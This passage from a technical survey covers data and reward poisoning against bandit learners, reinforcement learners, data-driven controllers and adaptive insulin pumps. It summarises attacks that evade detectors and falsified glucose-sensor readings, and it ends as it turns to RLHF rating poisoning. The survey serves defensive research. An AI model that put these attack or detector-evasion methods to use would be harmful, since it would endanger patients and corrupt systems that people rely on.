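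Learners that update overnight fall between these cases. Liu and Shroff point out that such a learner follows a fixed rule between updates, so a false reward recorded in the morning has no effect until night. That gives the operator several hours to check the stored rewards, whereas a learner that updates after every reward leaves no time for a check. Keeping a copy of the previous rule would also let the operator undo a bad update.

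## 2018 to 2026: learners built to withstand false rewards

An adversary can mislead an ordinary bandit learner over T rounds by changing its rewards by a total of about log T, because the learner soon stops testing an option that looks poor. A robust learner keeps testing that option often enough to discover the mistake. False rewards still increase its regret, but its designers want the regret to grow with the amount of false data rather than the length of the run.

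Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, gave this aim a precise form. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a program keeps making searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. Most of the feedback is still genuine. They measure the false part with the corruption budget:

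C = the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward in that round

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 1,000 lets the adversary rewrite every reward in 1,000 rounds or shift rewards by 0.1 in 10,000 rounds. A change counts against the budget even if the learner picks a different option in that round. The adversary sees the true rewards, the past choices and the probability that the learner will pick each option next, but must commit to the changes before the learner chooses.

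### Parallel learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues start from a learner that tries all options in turn. After n trials of an option, its average reward has a margin of error of roughly √(log T / n). The learner permanently drops an option once its average trails another's by more than the sum of their margins. An adversary who falsifies the early rewards can make the learner drop the best option.

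If the designer knows C, the total amount by which an attacker can change the rewards, the repair is simple. Those changes can move an average over n trials by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to its margin. With C at 1,000, the extra margin is still 0.1 after 10,000 trials. The wider margin keeps the learner from eliminating the best option, but the learner needs more trials even when nobody attacks.

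Random sampling avoids most of that burden. The designer can run a second, slow copy of the learner and use it in one round out of every C, chosen at random. The adversary cannot predict which rounds these will be, so on average the slow copy receives false data totaling 1. With 99% probability, it receives no more than 7.6 while it is still comparing options. A fast copy handles the other rounds, and whenever the slow copy drops an option, the fast copy must drop it too.

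When C is unknown, the full algorithm runs about log₂ T copies, or 20 for a million rounds, and uses each copy half as often as the one before. If C is 1,000, the tenth copy, used about once in 1,024 rounds, is slow enough to trust. Nobody has to identify that copy beforehand, because slower copies always overrule faster ones.

The drawback is delay. Faster copies may make the wrong choice about a thousand times for each trial the tenth copy collects, so C multiplies the regret. If two headlines differ by 0.1, as in the earlier example, the margin above requires about 5,500 trials of each. The tenth copy would need 11 million rounds to collect them, so a run of a million rounds would end before it reached a decision.

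### Adding the loss instead of multiplying it

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm that never drops an option. It works in stages, each roughly four times as long as the last. At the end of each stage, it estimates the gap in reward between each option and the best one, using only the rewards from that stage. In the next stage, it tries each option in proportion to 1/(estimated gap)², so even an option that looks bad gets some trials.

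BARBAR chooses at random within a stage, which spreads the false data evenly. Suppose the adversary alters rewards by a total of c in a stage of N rounds. An option chosen with probability p is tried about pN times and receives false data totaling at most about pc. Its average therefore moves by no more than about c/N, however rarely the learner tries it.

Later stages correct the error. In the proof, the effect of an earlier false reward on the estimated gaps shrinks eightfold with each stage, while the stages lengthen fourfold. The regret it causes therefore halves with each stage, and because the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2, the total extra regret is proportional to C.

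With K options, and Δᵢ for the gap between option i and the best one, the two guarantees grow as follows, leaving out constants and repeated logarithmic factors:

Lykouris and colleagues: (K C + log T) × the sum of 1/Δᵢ

Gupta and colleagues: K C + log T × the sum of 1/Δᵢ

The table applies them to the two headlines over T = 1,000,000 rounds. Always choosing the worse headline would lose 100,000.

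| Corruption budget C | C multiplies the regret | C adds to the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 138 |
| 100 | 2,138 | 338 |
| 1,000 | 20,138 | 2,138 |
| 10,000 | 200,138, above the maximum possible | 20,138 |

These figures compare growth and do not predict actual losses. With the missing logarithm restored, the multiplied figure for C = 1,000 rises to about 290,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. BARBAR also has large constants. For a 1% chance of failure, its formula gives a first stage of about 21,000 rounds, split evenly between the headlines. That stage alone loses about 1,060.

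BARBAR's short memory also makes it vulnerable. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an adversary hides the best option's rewards for one whole stage. The learner then loses everything it had learned, and the next stage is K times as long as it would have been, with its trials split evenly among all the options. This is why K multiplies C in the guarantee. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner can avoid this factor without being given C.

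Researchers have since extended the approach to other kinds of bandit. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions for options described by shared features, for options connected in a graph, for feedback that only compares two options, and for several cooperating learners. It adds a version for learners that choose a ranked list of items.

### Why a loss of order C is unavoidable

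Gupta and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better than a loss proportional to C. Suppose one option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each of 2,000 rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the expected budget C is 1,000. In these rounds both options produce the same pattern of feedback, so the learner can only guess. It guesses wrong half the time and loses 1,000 on average, even if it knows C.

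This limit also applies when the options have similar rewards. An adversary can hide a difference of 0.1 by changing rewards by only 0.1 per round, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for 10,000 rounds. A learner that guesses throughout picks the worse option in half of those rounds and loses 0.1 each time, or 500 in total.

This lower limit is the least that any learner must lose, so it is consistent with the small-budget attacks on ordinary learners. An ordinary learner can lose vastly more than the limit because it keeps making the wrong choice after the adversary has almost stopped altering rewards. Against BARBAR, an adversary who commits in advance must keep altering rewards, and needs a budget proportional to T to keep the learner wrong for most of the run.

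### Adversaries who see the choice first

The attacks that need little total change also rely on an adversary who waits for the learner's choice. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) extends Liu and Shroff's result to learners whose regret grows as a fixed power of log T. The expected total change needed to defeat these learners grows at the same rate as their regret. This includes BARBAR, whose expected regret grows as (log T)². For a million rounds, (log T)² is only 191, before constants.

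Rangi and colleagues also summarize a learner by Bogunovic and colleagues that withstands an adversary who waits, provided the adversary's budget has a firm cap. Its guaranteed regret is of order √T even without an attack. The next table compares guarantees with two headlines, a million rounds, and C = 1,000, again omitting constants.

| When the adversary commits | Is C known? | Growth of the regret | Value |
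|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Yes | C + log T / Δ | 1,138 |
| Before the choice | No | K C + log T / Δ | 2,138 |
| After the choice | Yes | √T + C log T | About 14,800 |
| After the choice | No | √T + C log T + C² | Over 1 million, so no protection |

The guarantee in the last row also requires restrictive conditions, such as a sufficiently small C. Knowing C therefore helps most against the stronger adversary, but a designer will rarely know it. Guessing too high wastes trials in every run, and guessing too low removes the guarantee, as happened in Ma and Zhou's simulations.

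### Checking a few rewards at the source

Rangi and colleagues let the learner spend resources to obtain a verified reward through a secure channel or an audit. Their simplest design verifies every reward until it has identified the best option with high confidence. It then chooses that option for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback.

The number of checks grows as log T / Δ² for each inferior option. For the two headlines, this is about 1,400 checks in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Regret stays on the order of log T even if the adversary falsifies every unverified reward. Rangi and colleagues also prove that a learner needs on the order of log T checks to keep its regret that low.

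Once the learner commits to an option, it behaves like a fixed controller and cannot adapt to a real change in readers' tastes. The proofs assume that the true averages never change. There is also a small chance that the learner never reaches the confidence level it needs to commit and keeps exploring until the end. Rangi and colleagues offer another version based on UCB that mixes checking with ordinary learning.

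A fixed limit on the number of checks weakens the protection. If the learner has at most B checks over T rounds with K options, and the adversary has no budget limit, regret of order T √(K / B) is unavoidable on some problems. For a million rounds, two options and 1,000 checks, this is about 45,000. The options in these problems are so similar that the learner would need far more checks to tell them apart.

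If the adversary also has a limited budget and commits to its corruption before the learner chooses, Rangi and colleagues combine checks with BARBAR. The learner verifies the first trials of each option, then keeps its estimate within a range around the verified average, much as projection keeps a controller's settings within bounds. Leaving out K and logarithmic factors, the extra regret is the smaller of C and T/√B, where C is the adversary's budget, T is the number of rounds and B is the number of checks. With 1,000 checks in a million rounds, T/√B is about 32,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only against a larger budget than that. For C = 1,000, they would help only if the learner checked every reward.

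Limiting rewards to their normal range also makes attacks somewhat harder. Rangi and colleagues prove that UCB then withstands any attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than log T. Zuo's attack needs a total change of only about √(log T), but it relies on alterations of unlimited size.

### Altered actions

An adversary can also mislead a learner without altering the reward, by replacing the action the learner chose. If the learner chooses headline A and someone displays headline B instead, the learner credits B's genuine reward to A. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, proved that an adversary can steer UCB toward a chosen option by changing about log T of its T actions. The attack cannot promote the worst option with so few changes, because the adversary has no worse action to substitute for the others.

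Their defense requires a known upper limit L on the number of altered actions. After N trials of an option, those alterations can have moved its average by at most

L/N × the difference between the best and worst options

The learner first tries every option 2L times to estimate that difference. It then follows the UCB rule, adding this possible error to each option's bonus, so an option that looks poor only because of altered actions still gets more trials. Regret grows as log T or L, whichever is larger.

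Liu and Lai simulated 10 options over 10 million rounds, with L set to 3,000 and at most 2,000 altered actions. The defended learner chose the best option almost as often as ordinary UCB without an attack, while undefended UCB usually chose a worse option when attacked. The initial trials took 60,000 rounds. With the options' average rewards spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0, these trials added about 27,000 to the regret, with or without an attack.

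### Testing for altered rewards

A learner can look for signs of false rewards instead of tolerating them. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a test based on the fact that an option's genuine rewards all come from one unchanging distribution. After each trial, the test computes an interval around the option's average reward so far. It raises an alarm if the intervals from different times have no value in common. The chance of any false alarm over the whole run is at most δ, which the designer chooses.

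In the two-headline example, with noise of about 0.1 and δ at 5%, the interval extends 0.31 either side of the average after one trial and 0.05 after 100 trials. If headline A's first score is 0.5 and its average over 100 trials is 0.1, the intervals run from 0.19 to 0.81 and from 0.05 to 0.15. They do not overlap, which triggers the alarm.

In simulations with 10 and 30 options, the test usually caught the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues, which depends on large alterations near the start. But an adversary who knows the test can sometimes evade it. Against UCB and epsilon-greedy, an attack that escapes detection will very probably fail if the learner's first-round score exceeds the true average of the adversary's target by more than the one-trial interval. Wang and colleagues prove that otherwise an undetected attack can succeed with high probability, using alterations that total on the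 order of log T.

In the headline example, the first score would have to be above 0.71 to protect the learner. Headline A averages only 0.5, so this would rarely happen. The test works best when the adversary promotes an option much worse than the others, which is also when the attack would do the most damage.

Wang and colleagues also construct low-regret learners against which undetected attacks almost always succeed, so adding the test does not protect every algorithm. They do not study how to respond to an alarm, although they mention restarting the reward estimates.

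Learners can withstand some adversaries without a detector. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Feng, Parkes and Xu that UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are robust to an adversary who cannot lower any reward, such as a seller who can only praise their own product.

### Robust learning over many states

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) presents a defense for settings where actions also affect the next state. The adversary has no budget limit but predictably makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts a target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin.

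An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible makes competing actions look worse only as far as necessary, so several of them trail the target by exactly the same margin. The defense identifies these ties and works out which true rewards could have produced them. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across those possibilities. This policy is guaranteed to score at least as high under the true rewards as under the false ones.

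In a simulated chain of four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34 and the adversary's target policy had −0.42. The defense scored 0.03, recovering more than half of the loss. It also outscored the target policy in two larger simulations with 9 and 18 states. However, the guarantee does not cover this comparison, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defense can do worse than the target policy in some problems.

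The defense needs an upper limit on the adversary's margin. If the limit is too low, the defense returns exactly the policy the adversary wanted. A limit that is too high may make the defense abandon the best policy when nobody has attacked. An adversary who knows about the defense could choose a larger margin, but would have to change the rewards more. In the simulations, random noise added after the attack also broke the exact ties and made the defense less effective.

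Other researchers extended the corruption budget to tasks that a learner repeats in episodes. According to Banihashem and colleagues, these learners tolerate arbitrary changes in a limited number of episodes. They don't assume that the adversary is sparing with its changes, but they do need most episodes to be genuine.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask when a problem protects an ordinary learner. Their test for linear problems searches for a set of false rewards that meets three conditions:

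- the target policy's own rewards stay unchanged
- in every state the target policy visits, its action beats every other action by some margin
- the rewards stay within a size limit and remain a linear function of the known features

A computer can find the largest possible margin efficiently. If that margin is positive, an adversary has to alter rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a low-regret learner does less and less often. If the margin is zero or negative, there is at least one standard learner on which an adversary cannot impose that policy while keeping the total change to rewards small.

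They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, after learning an approximate linear description of each. For each task, they collected 100 descriptions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as resistant, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Simulated task | Attack reached its goal, predicted vulnerable | Attack reached its goal, predicted resistant |
|---|---|---|
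| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | 100% | 9% |
| MountainCar, a car climbing out of a valley | 98% | 12% |
| Pendulum, balancing a pole | 97% | 7% |

The same task could be vulnerable or resistant depending on how the learner represents it. Resistance also applies only to one exact target policy, and an adversary may be able to impose a similar one.

Resistance to false rewards can also limit what the learner can learn. In the earlier discount example, if 10% really were the best discount, the learner could not learn that from genuine rewards either.

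### Evidence from working systems

Lykouris, Gupta, Rangi and their colleagues support their defenses with proofs. Liu and Lai ran their tests in simulation, as did Wang, Banihashem, Aguilar Escamilla and their colleagues. None of these papers reports a trial on a live service or physical device.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, come closer to a specific application, but they also use simulation. Their learner controls a radio transmitter and a panel that reflects its signal toward the receivers. They consider many earlier defenses too demanding for this use because those need heavy computation or access to several environments. Their defense limits extreme rewards and uses the mean and variance to filter out unusual ones. They report that it maintained the network's performance under attack. Such a filter is less suited to small alterations within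 the normal range, like those Ma and Zhou used against Exp3.

A live trial would be harder to evaluate than a simulation, where researchers set every option's true average reward and can easily calculate the learner's regret. On a news site, they would not know those averages or how much of the feedback is false. To measure a defense there, they would need a separate set of trusted rewards or permission to falsify some of the site's feedback themselves.

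## 2021 to 2026: controllers and medical devices that keep learning

When a learning program controls a physical process, false data can push that process off course. In a medical device, that process takes place in a patient's body. Since 2021, most research on this problem has studied controllers that learn only once, from a recorded batch of data. Very few published studies directly test a controller that adapts while it runs, although several insulin pumps already adapt this way.

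### Poisoning the record behind a controller

In data-driven control, engineers run an experiment, record the commands and the measurements that followed, and compute the controller's settings from that record instead of from a mathematical model of the process. The settings usually stay fixed afterward. Data poisoning means altering the record before the settings are computed, which can make the controller misbehave later even if every live sensor reading is correct.

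Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, studied a method in which the designer specifies how the finished loop should respond and a program finds the controller settings that best fit a record of past commands and readings. Their adversary knew the method and could read the record but did not know the process being controlled. It could change the recorded values only by a small fraction of their overall size. It tried to make the settings fit the genuine data badly, but did not specifically aim for instability.

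The simulations used a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard test problem, with 512 recorded points and six settings. One experiment switched the command on and then off, while the other varied it at random throughout. The table shows how often the resulting loop was unstable in 512 simulations.

| Experiment | Largest change to commands | Readings changed by up to 1% | Up to 3.7% | Up to 5.7% |
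|---|---|---|---|---|
| On and off | 10% | 0.8% | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| On and off | 20% | 47.1% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Varied | 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| Varied | 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |
| Either | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the adversary altered only the readings, the loop became unstable in just one run in 512, with readings changed by up to 5%. Random noise of up to 20% in the commands also did little harm. Russo and Proutiere therefore recommend strictly checking the recorded commands. This should be fairly easy, because the designer chose those commands and can keep a separate copy.

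They also derived a limit on how far an attack can move the settings. The limit is tighter when the experiment is more varied, which fits Åström's argument that varied data determine each setting better. Yet the varied experiment produced the highest rates of instability, possibly because even a small change in its settings can make a loop unstable.

King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, gave the adversary more knowledge and a more specific goal. In linear quadratic control, the best controller minimizes a total cost that, for a single variable, adds up

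q x² + r u²

over time. Here x is the distance from the target, u is the command, and q and r set how much each matters. The learner estimates the process from the record and then computes the best controller for it. The adversary knew this whole procedure, altered only the recorded states, and wanted the learner to arrive at one particular controller.

In a simulation of a car's active suspension, the adversary aimed for a controller suited to a spring one eighth as stiff as the real one. The setting that responds to the position of the car's body moved from −0.31 to −1.70, close to the adversary's goal of −1.74. The car then took slightly longer to settle, which would make the ride less comfortable. In a second simulated system, with randomly chosen properties, the attack delayed settling much more. King and colleagues left methods of detecting the attack to future work.

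In April 2026, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved a much broader result in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*. Their adversary knows neither the process nor the design method and alters only the recorded states. They assume a linear process, a record of every state variable, and an experiment varied enough to determine how the process behaves. The adversary can then always alter the record so that any linear controller that looks stable based on the altered data destabilizes the real process.

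The proof uses the fact that a linear loop multiplies certain patterns of movement by a fixed factor at each step. A pattern fades if its factor is smaller than 1 in size and grows if the factor is larger. The poisoned record makes the apparent factors differ so much from the true ones that any factor that looks smaller than 1 is really larger. This difference is the same for every controller, so a different design method does not help. If the difference is smaller, at least one controller is stable both according to the poisoned record and in reality, but the designer cannot reliably identify it.

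In a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, the design software reported a stable loop while the real states grew exponentially. Adding moderate measurement noise did not prevent this. However, the falsified states moved far from the real ones within a few steps, so a check for physically plausible values might have caught them. The large alterations help explain why changing readings alone was enough here but almost never in Russo and Proutiere's tests.

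### Testing the record for poison

A designer can fit a linear model to the record and examine the residuals, as a detector does with live readings. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) considered several such tests. One checks whether the recorded commands help explain the readings. In an example with 1,000 samples, the test value was about 233 for a genuine record and 0.15 when the recorded commands had no connection to the readings.

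Another test checks whether the residuals are larger than ordinary noise would make them. Any alteration made without knowledge of the noise tends to increase them, but the designer has to know the normal noise level. Their order also contains evidence. If an adversary adds dₖ to the reading at step k, the apparent disturbance between that step and the next changes by

dₖ₊₁ − A dₖ

where A describes how the process moves by itself. Each false reading therefore affects two neighboring residuals, first as the outcome of one step and then as the starting point of the next. This can leave a correlation that normal noise would not produce.

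In simulations with 200 samples, the test of residual size easily detected an attack that made the residuals as large as possible, even when the alterations were small. Russo then considered an adversary who kept the results of all these tests close to normal. With 500 samples, this adversary still caused large errors in the estimated process, undetected by the tests. Russo suggests encryption or a watermark, which would add evidence that the readings alone do not contain.

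*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (October 2026) reports a similar result for an adversary who alters readings as they arrive during the experiment. The paper assumes that this adversary knows the true process. In the resulting loop, the fastest-growing pattern grew by a factor of 2.674 at every step, while the anomaly score stayed at practically zero.

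In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved that if an adversary can rewrite even one sensor's stored record, no test of the dataset can guarantee detection. Because the designer doesn't know exactly how each sensor relates to the state of the process, a falsified record from one process can be identical to a genuine record from another, and any test will give the same result for both.

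Knowing how many sensors are corrupted does not help either. The recovery result by Fawzi and colleagues differs because it assumes a known model, including what each sensor measures. Without that knowledge, five sensors that agree may all be right, or the adversary may have rewritten some of their readings to match a different process. Ruling out the second possibility requires information from outside the dataset, such as knowing that some of the readings were kept in protected storage.

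### What fresh data can repair

Live measurements are one such source. A tank shows how they can correct a controller designed from a poisoned record. If x is the water level's distance from its target and u is the pumping command, then

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + b uₖ

where b is the effect of one unit of pumping. The true value of b is 1, but the poisoned record makes it look like one third. The controller divides the distance by its estimate of b and pumps that much in the opposite direction. It therefore pumps three times too hard, and the level overshoots to twice its original distance on the other side.

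The table compares three ways to continue, assuming all live readings are correct. The second controller combines new measurements with the poisoned record, which initially has ten times the weight of the first new measurement. The third erases the record and uses only new measurements. Each figure is the distance from the target.

| Controller | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
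|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 | −32 |
| Adaptive, keeps the old record | 1 | −2 | 3.1 | −2.9 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Adaptive, uses new data only | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed controller never recovers, but the second does because its large mistakes produce informative data that soon outweigh the old data. Its error triples before it shrinks, however, which could seriously harm a patient even if a tank can tolerate it. The third controller recovers fastest here because the example has no measurement noise. In a noisy process, discarding all the old data would make the first new estimates unreliable.

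Shinohara and colleagues developed a more careful version of this idea. Their controller predicts the future by combining stretches of recorded data instead of fitting an explicit model. At first it uses only the commands and the readings from protected sensors. Once its own commands have varied enough, it uses live measurements to reconstruct the true values of the poisoned data, then returns to using every sensor.

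The reconstruction is provably exact if the protected sensors are enough to determine the state and the live readings are clean. Under further conditions, the controller eventually performs as well as one given a model of the process from the start. Until then, it cannot guarantee that the quantities measured by the unprotected sensors stay within safe limits. The proof does not cover an adversary who can alter both the old record and the live readings.

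### Poisoning a controller while it runs

Chekan and Langbort (2020), in *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)*, tested a controller that adapts during operation. They thought a wrong estimate could lead to wrong commands and make matters worse, but new measurements could also correct the damage if the attack was limited.

The controller stores past states and commands in a database. It uses them to calculate a range of models that probably includes the true process, then acts as though the most favorable model in the range were correct. It changes its policy only when the database has become much more informative. Its regret is the extra loss it incurs compared with a controller given the true model from the start. Without an attack, regret grows as √T over T steps.

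The adversary alters only older entries in the database, up to a known limit, and not the current reading. The controller therefore responds to the correct state but uses settings based on a false history. Checking each entry as it arrives would not reveal the attack, because the adversary alters it later.

Chekan and Langbort simulated a process with one state variable 50 times, for 8,000 steps each. Under attack, the regret appeared to grow in proportion to T, so the controller kept losing performance instead of learning to avoid the loss. They then widened the range of models to allow for the largest possible alteration, much as a robust bandit learner widens its margin of error. This kept the estimates close to the true values in the simulation.

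The theoretical benefit of the remedy is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, regret grows in proportion to T, but according to a later passage, it grows more slowly. If the adversary keeps making alterations of the same size, the paper's upper bound grows at least as fast as T^1.5, so it supports neither claim.

The simulated process was also unusual in that even a bad controller had almost no chance of destabilizing it. It carried over only a thousandth of its state from one step to the next and barely responded to commands. The test shows that a poisoned history can keep an adaptive controller's costs high, but not what would happen in a process that depends on good control.

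This remains one of very few direct tests. Russo and King and colleagues both left attacks on controllers that learn online to future work.

### What current medical devices adapt

Marketed devices adapt much less freely than these research controllers. They revise a few numbers inside a fixed program, and users or clinicians still choose some of the limits.

The MiniMed 780G insulin pump updates its estimate of the user's insulin needs once a day, based on the insulin delivered over the previous few days. The user chooses a glucose target from a short list and sets the carbohydrate ratio used to calculate meal doses. The Omnipod 5 revises its background insulin rate at each pod change.

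The iLet learns more of its settings. The user enters a body weight at the start and announces meals by rough size instead of counting carbohydrates. The pump learns the background, correction and meal doses through use. This removes many opportunities for user error, but no clinician has entered a separate set of doses to compare with the learned ones.

Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) reduces the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by delivering electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, which the implant also uses to measure brain activity. Medtronic's version, which the FDA approved in February 2025, raises or lowers the strength of stimulation as a brain signal crosses thresholds set by a clinician. Despite being called adaptive, the device is a fixed controller in control engineering terms, because the thresholds and the permitted range of stimulation do not change.

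| Device | What changes automatically | How often | What people set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Insulin delivery and the estimate of insulin needs | Every five minutes and daily | Glucose target, meal ratio |
| Omnipod 5 | Insulin delivery and background rate | Every five minutes and at each pod change | Glucose target, meal ratio |
| iLet | Insulin delivery and the settings for background, correction and meal doses | Every five minutes, with learning over days | Body weight, glucose target |
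| Adaptive DBS | Stimulation strength | As the brain signal changes | Signal thresholds, lowest and highest strength |

A false brain signal could make an adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) system stimulate too weakly or too strongly, but only within the range the clinician set. Unlike the pumps' learned settings, the system's thresholds would be unchanged once the signal returned to normal.

### Algorithm changes approved in advance

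The FDA reviews a device before it goes on sale, and a significant change to its algorithm normally needs another review. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers list planned changes in their original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

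In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The protocol covers the data used for retraining, the performance each new version must reach, and how updates are delivered. A plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ between patients or hospitals.

These plans cover changes to the algorithm itself. A pump that recalculates a rate with a formula the FDA has already reviewed is still running the same algorithm. The FDA cleared one such pump, the Omnipod 5, in January 2022, before section 515C existed.

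False readings from one wearer normally affect only that wearer's pump, but if a manufacturer retrains an algorithm on data from many patients, poisoned data could affect every device that receives the update. A performance test before release offers some protection, but only if the test data are trustworthy. In Digge and colleagues' simulation, the controller passed a stability check because the check used the same poisoned record that was used to design the controller.

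### A real glucose sensor and a virtual patient

In September 2026, Bird, Mohan and colleagues, from Imperial College London's Singapore center and Nanyang Technological University, reported testing false data in an insulin loop with a real sensor (*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*). They connected a commercial continuous glucose monitor (CGM) to a simulated patient and OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller. The 2011 pump demonstrations had left out this step.

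The simulator calculates the virtual patient's glucose level once a minute. Two pumps mix a glucose solution with a glucose-free liquid to reproduce that level, and the mixture flows past the CGM. A smartphone passes the CGM's reading to OpenAPS, which calculates a dose. The simulator then works out how that dose would change the patient's glucose. A change in the programmed glucose level takes about two and a half minutes to show up at the sensor.

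The researchers used one virtual adult who ate a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. They ran the scenario three times normally and three times with falsely high readings for part of the run. They measured the sensor's error as the average of

|reading − true glucose| / true glucose

This average rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and OpenAPS suggested more insulin, with a clear peak at around 100 minutes. Bird and colleagues graph the insulin increase but do not give the total extra dose. They warn that an undetected attack of this kind could become life-threatening.

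The false readings stopped briefly a few times, and the CGM's values then returned to the true glucose level, which showed that the sensor itself was still measuring correctly. CGMs usually shut down when readings change in a way that suggests a fault, but this one kept working throughout the attack. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

Average sensor error is a poor measure of the attack's danger. Bird and colleagues cite 20% as a clinical limit for acceptable CGM accuracy, and the sensor's average error stayed below that even during the attack. Ordinary errors go in both directions, so their effects on insulin partly cancel out. The attack's false readings were all higher than the true glucose level and came close together, so the controller kept adjusting insulin in the same direction.

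The paper does not describe the controller adapting its settings during the test. The researchers had adjusted the settings to each virtual patient beforehand, and OpenAPS then calculated doses with predefined equations. Its inputs included recent insulin, so its state changed, but a fixed controller's state can change in the same way. OpenAPS has optional functions that revise some settings from past data, but the paper does not mention using them.

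The experiment therefore measures the immediate effect of false data on dosing. To study learned settings, researchers would have to keep the test running after the false readings ended and see whether later doses remained wrong. With real hardware running at normal speed, a test that covers two weeks of insulin history would take at least two weeks. A full simulation could run much faster but would leave out the behavior of the real sensor and its wireless link.

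### How much does adaptation add to the danger?

A rough calculation for the Omnipod 5 suggests that the lasting effect of a short fault could be much smaller than the immediate one. Suppose a person uses 40 units of insulin a day, and a faulty sensor raises this to 48 units a day for the three days of one pod. If the pump gave equal weight to the last four pods, the daily average would rise to 42 units. The background rate is half the average, so it would rise from 20 units a day to 21.

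While the fault lasted, the person would receive 8 extra units a day. Afterward, the learned background rate would be too high by 1 unit a day until the affected pod left the average. With correct glucose readings, the controller could reduce its delivery, which should offset some or all of that unit. If the fault lasted for all four pods, the background rate would rise by the full 20%, to 24 units a day.

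The next table compares the two types of controller more generally. "Simulation" means that researchers have demonstrated the effect only on a computer.

| Question | Fixed controller | Adaptive controller | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens at once? | A false reading can change the next dose | The same | Experiment for the fixed controller, inferred for the adaptive one |
| How long does a false reading matter? | Until it leaves the controller's state | Possibly until new data replace it in the settings | Inferred for medical devices |
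| Does stored history matter? | Not after the design is finished | Altered history can keep costs high | Simulation |
| Can readings alone change the settings? | No | Yes, including through small, persistent errors | Proved in theory and shown in simulation |
| What does the update path expose? | Deliberate software and setting changes | The same, plus any data used for automatic updates | Inferred |
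| Does the baseline for detecting errors move? | Not if the detector is also fixed | Yes, if the detector learns from the same data | Proved in theory |
| Can it recover from a poisoned design? | Only after someone redesigns it | Yes, with clean live data and other conditions | Proved in theory |
| Can it follow a real change or fault in the process? | Only within the limits of its original design | Yes, if the new data are informative and correct | Proved in theory for idealized processes |
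| Can it fit an individual patient better? | Only through manual adjustment | Yes, as when the Omnipod 5 corrects an unsuitable starting rate | Clinical study |

The moving baseline could be a particular problem for insulin pumps. An alarm might flag any day when a person receives 20% more insulin than usual. If "usual" means the average of the past two weeks, a slow rise might never trigger it. But illness or growth can raise a person's insulin needs by that much, and an alarm with a fixed baseline would then keep sounding needlessly.

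One compromise is to let the controller adapt while comparing its settings with an older, trusted copy. A large difference would give a clinician a reason to check the sensor and recent doses, though it would not prove that anything was wrong. After an attack or fault, restoring a copy from before the problem would keep most of what the pump had learned correctly, whereas a factory reset would erase everything it had learned. To choose the right copy, someone would have to know when the false readings began.

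## 2023 to 2026: language models trained on their users' ratings

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also form a closed loop with their users. The model writes an answer, a person rates it, and the company uses the ratings to train the next version. A model may serve millions of people, so a false rating from one of them can change the answers the others get.

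### From a rating to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r that matches people's choices as closely as possible. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

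If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher has about a 73% chance. The language model then writes many practice answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A related method, KTO, needs only ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all these methods, the ratings define a good answer, as rewards do for a bandit learner.

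### Fixed data and live feedback

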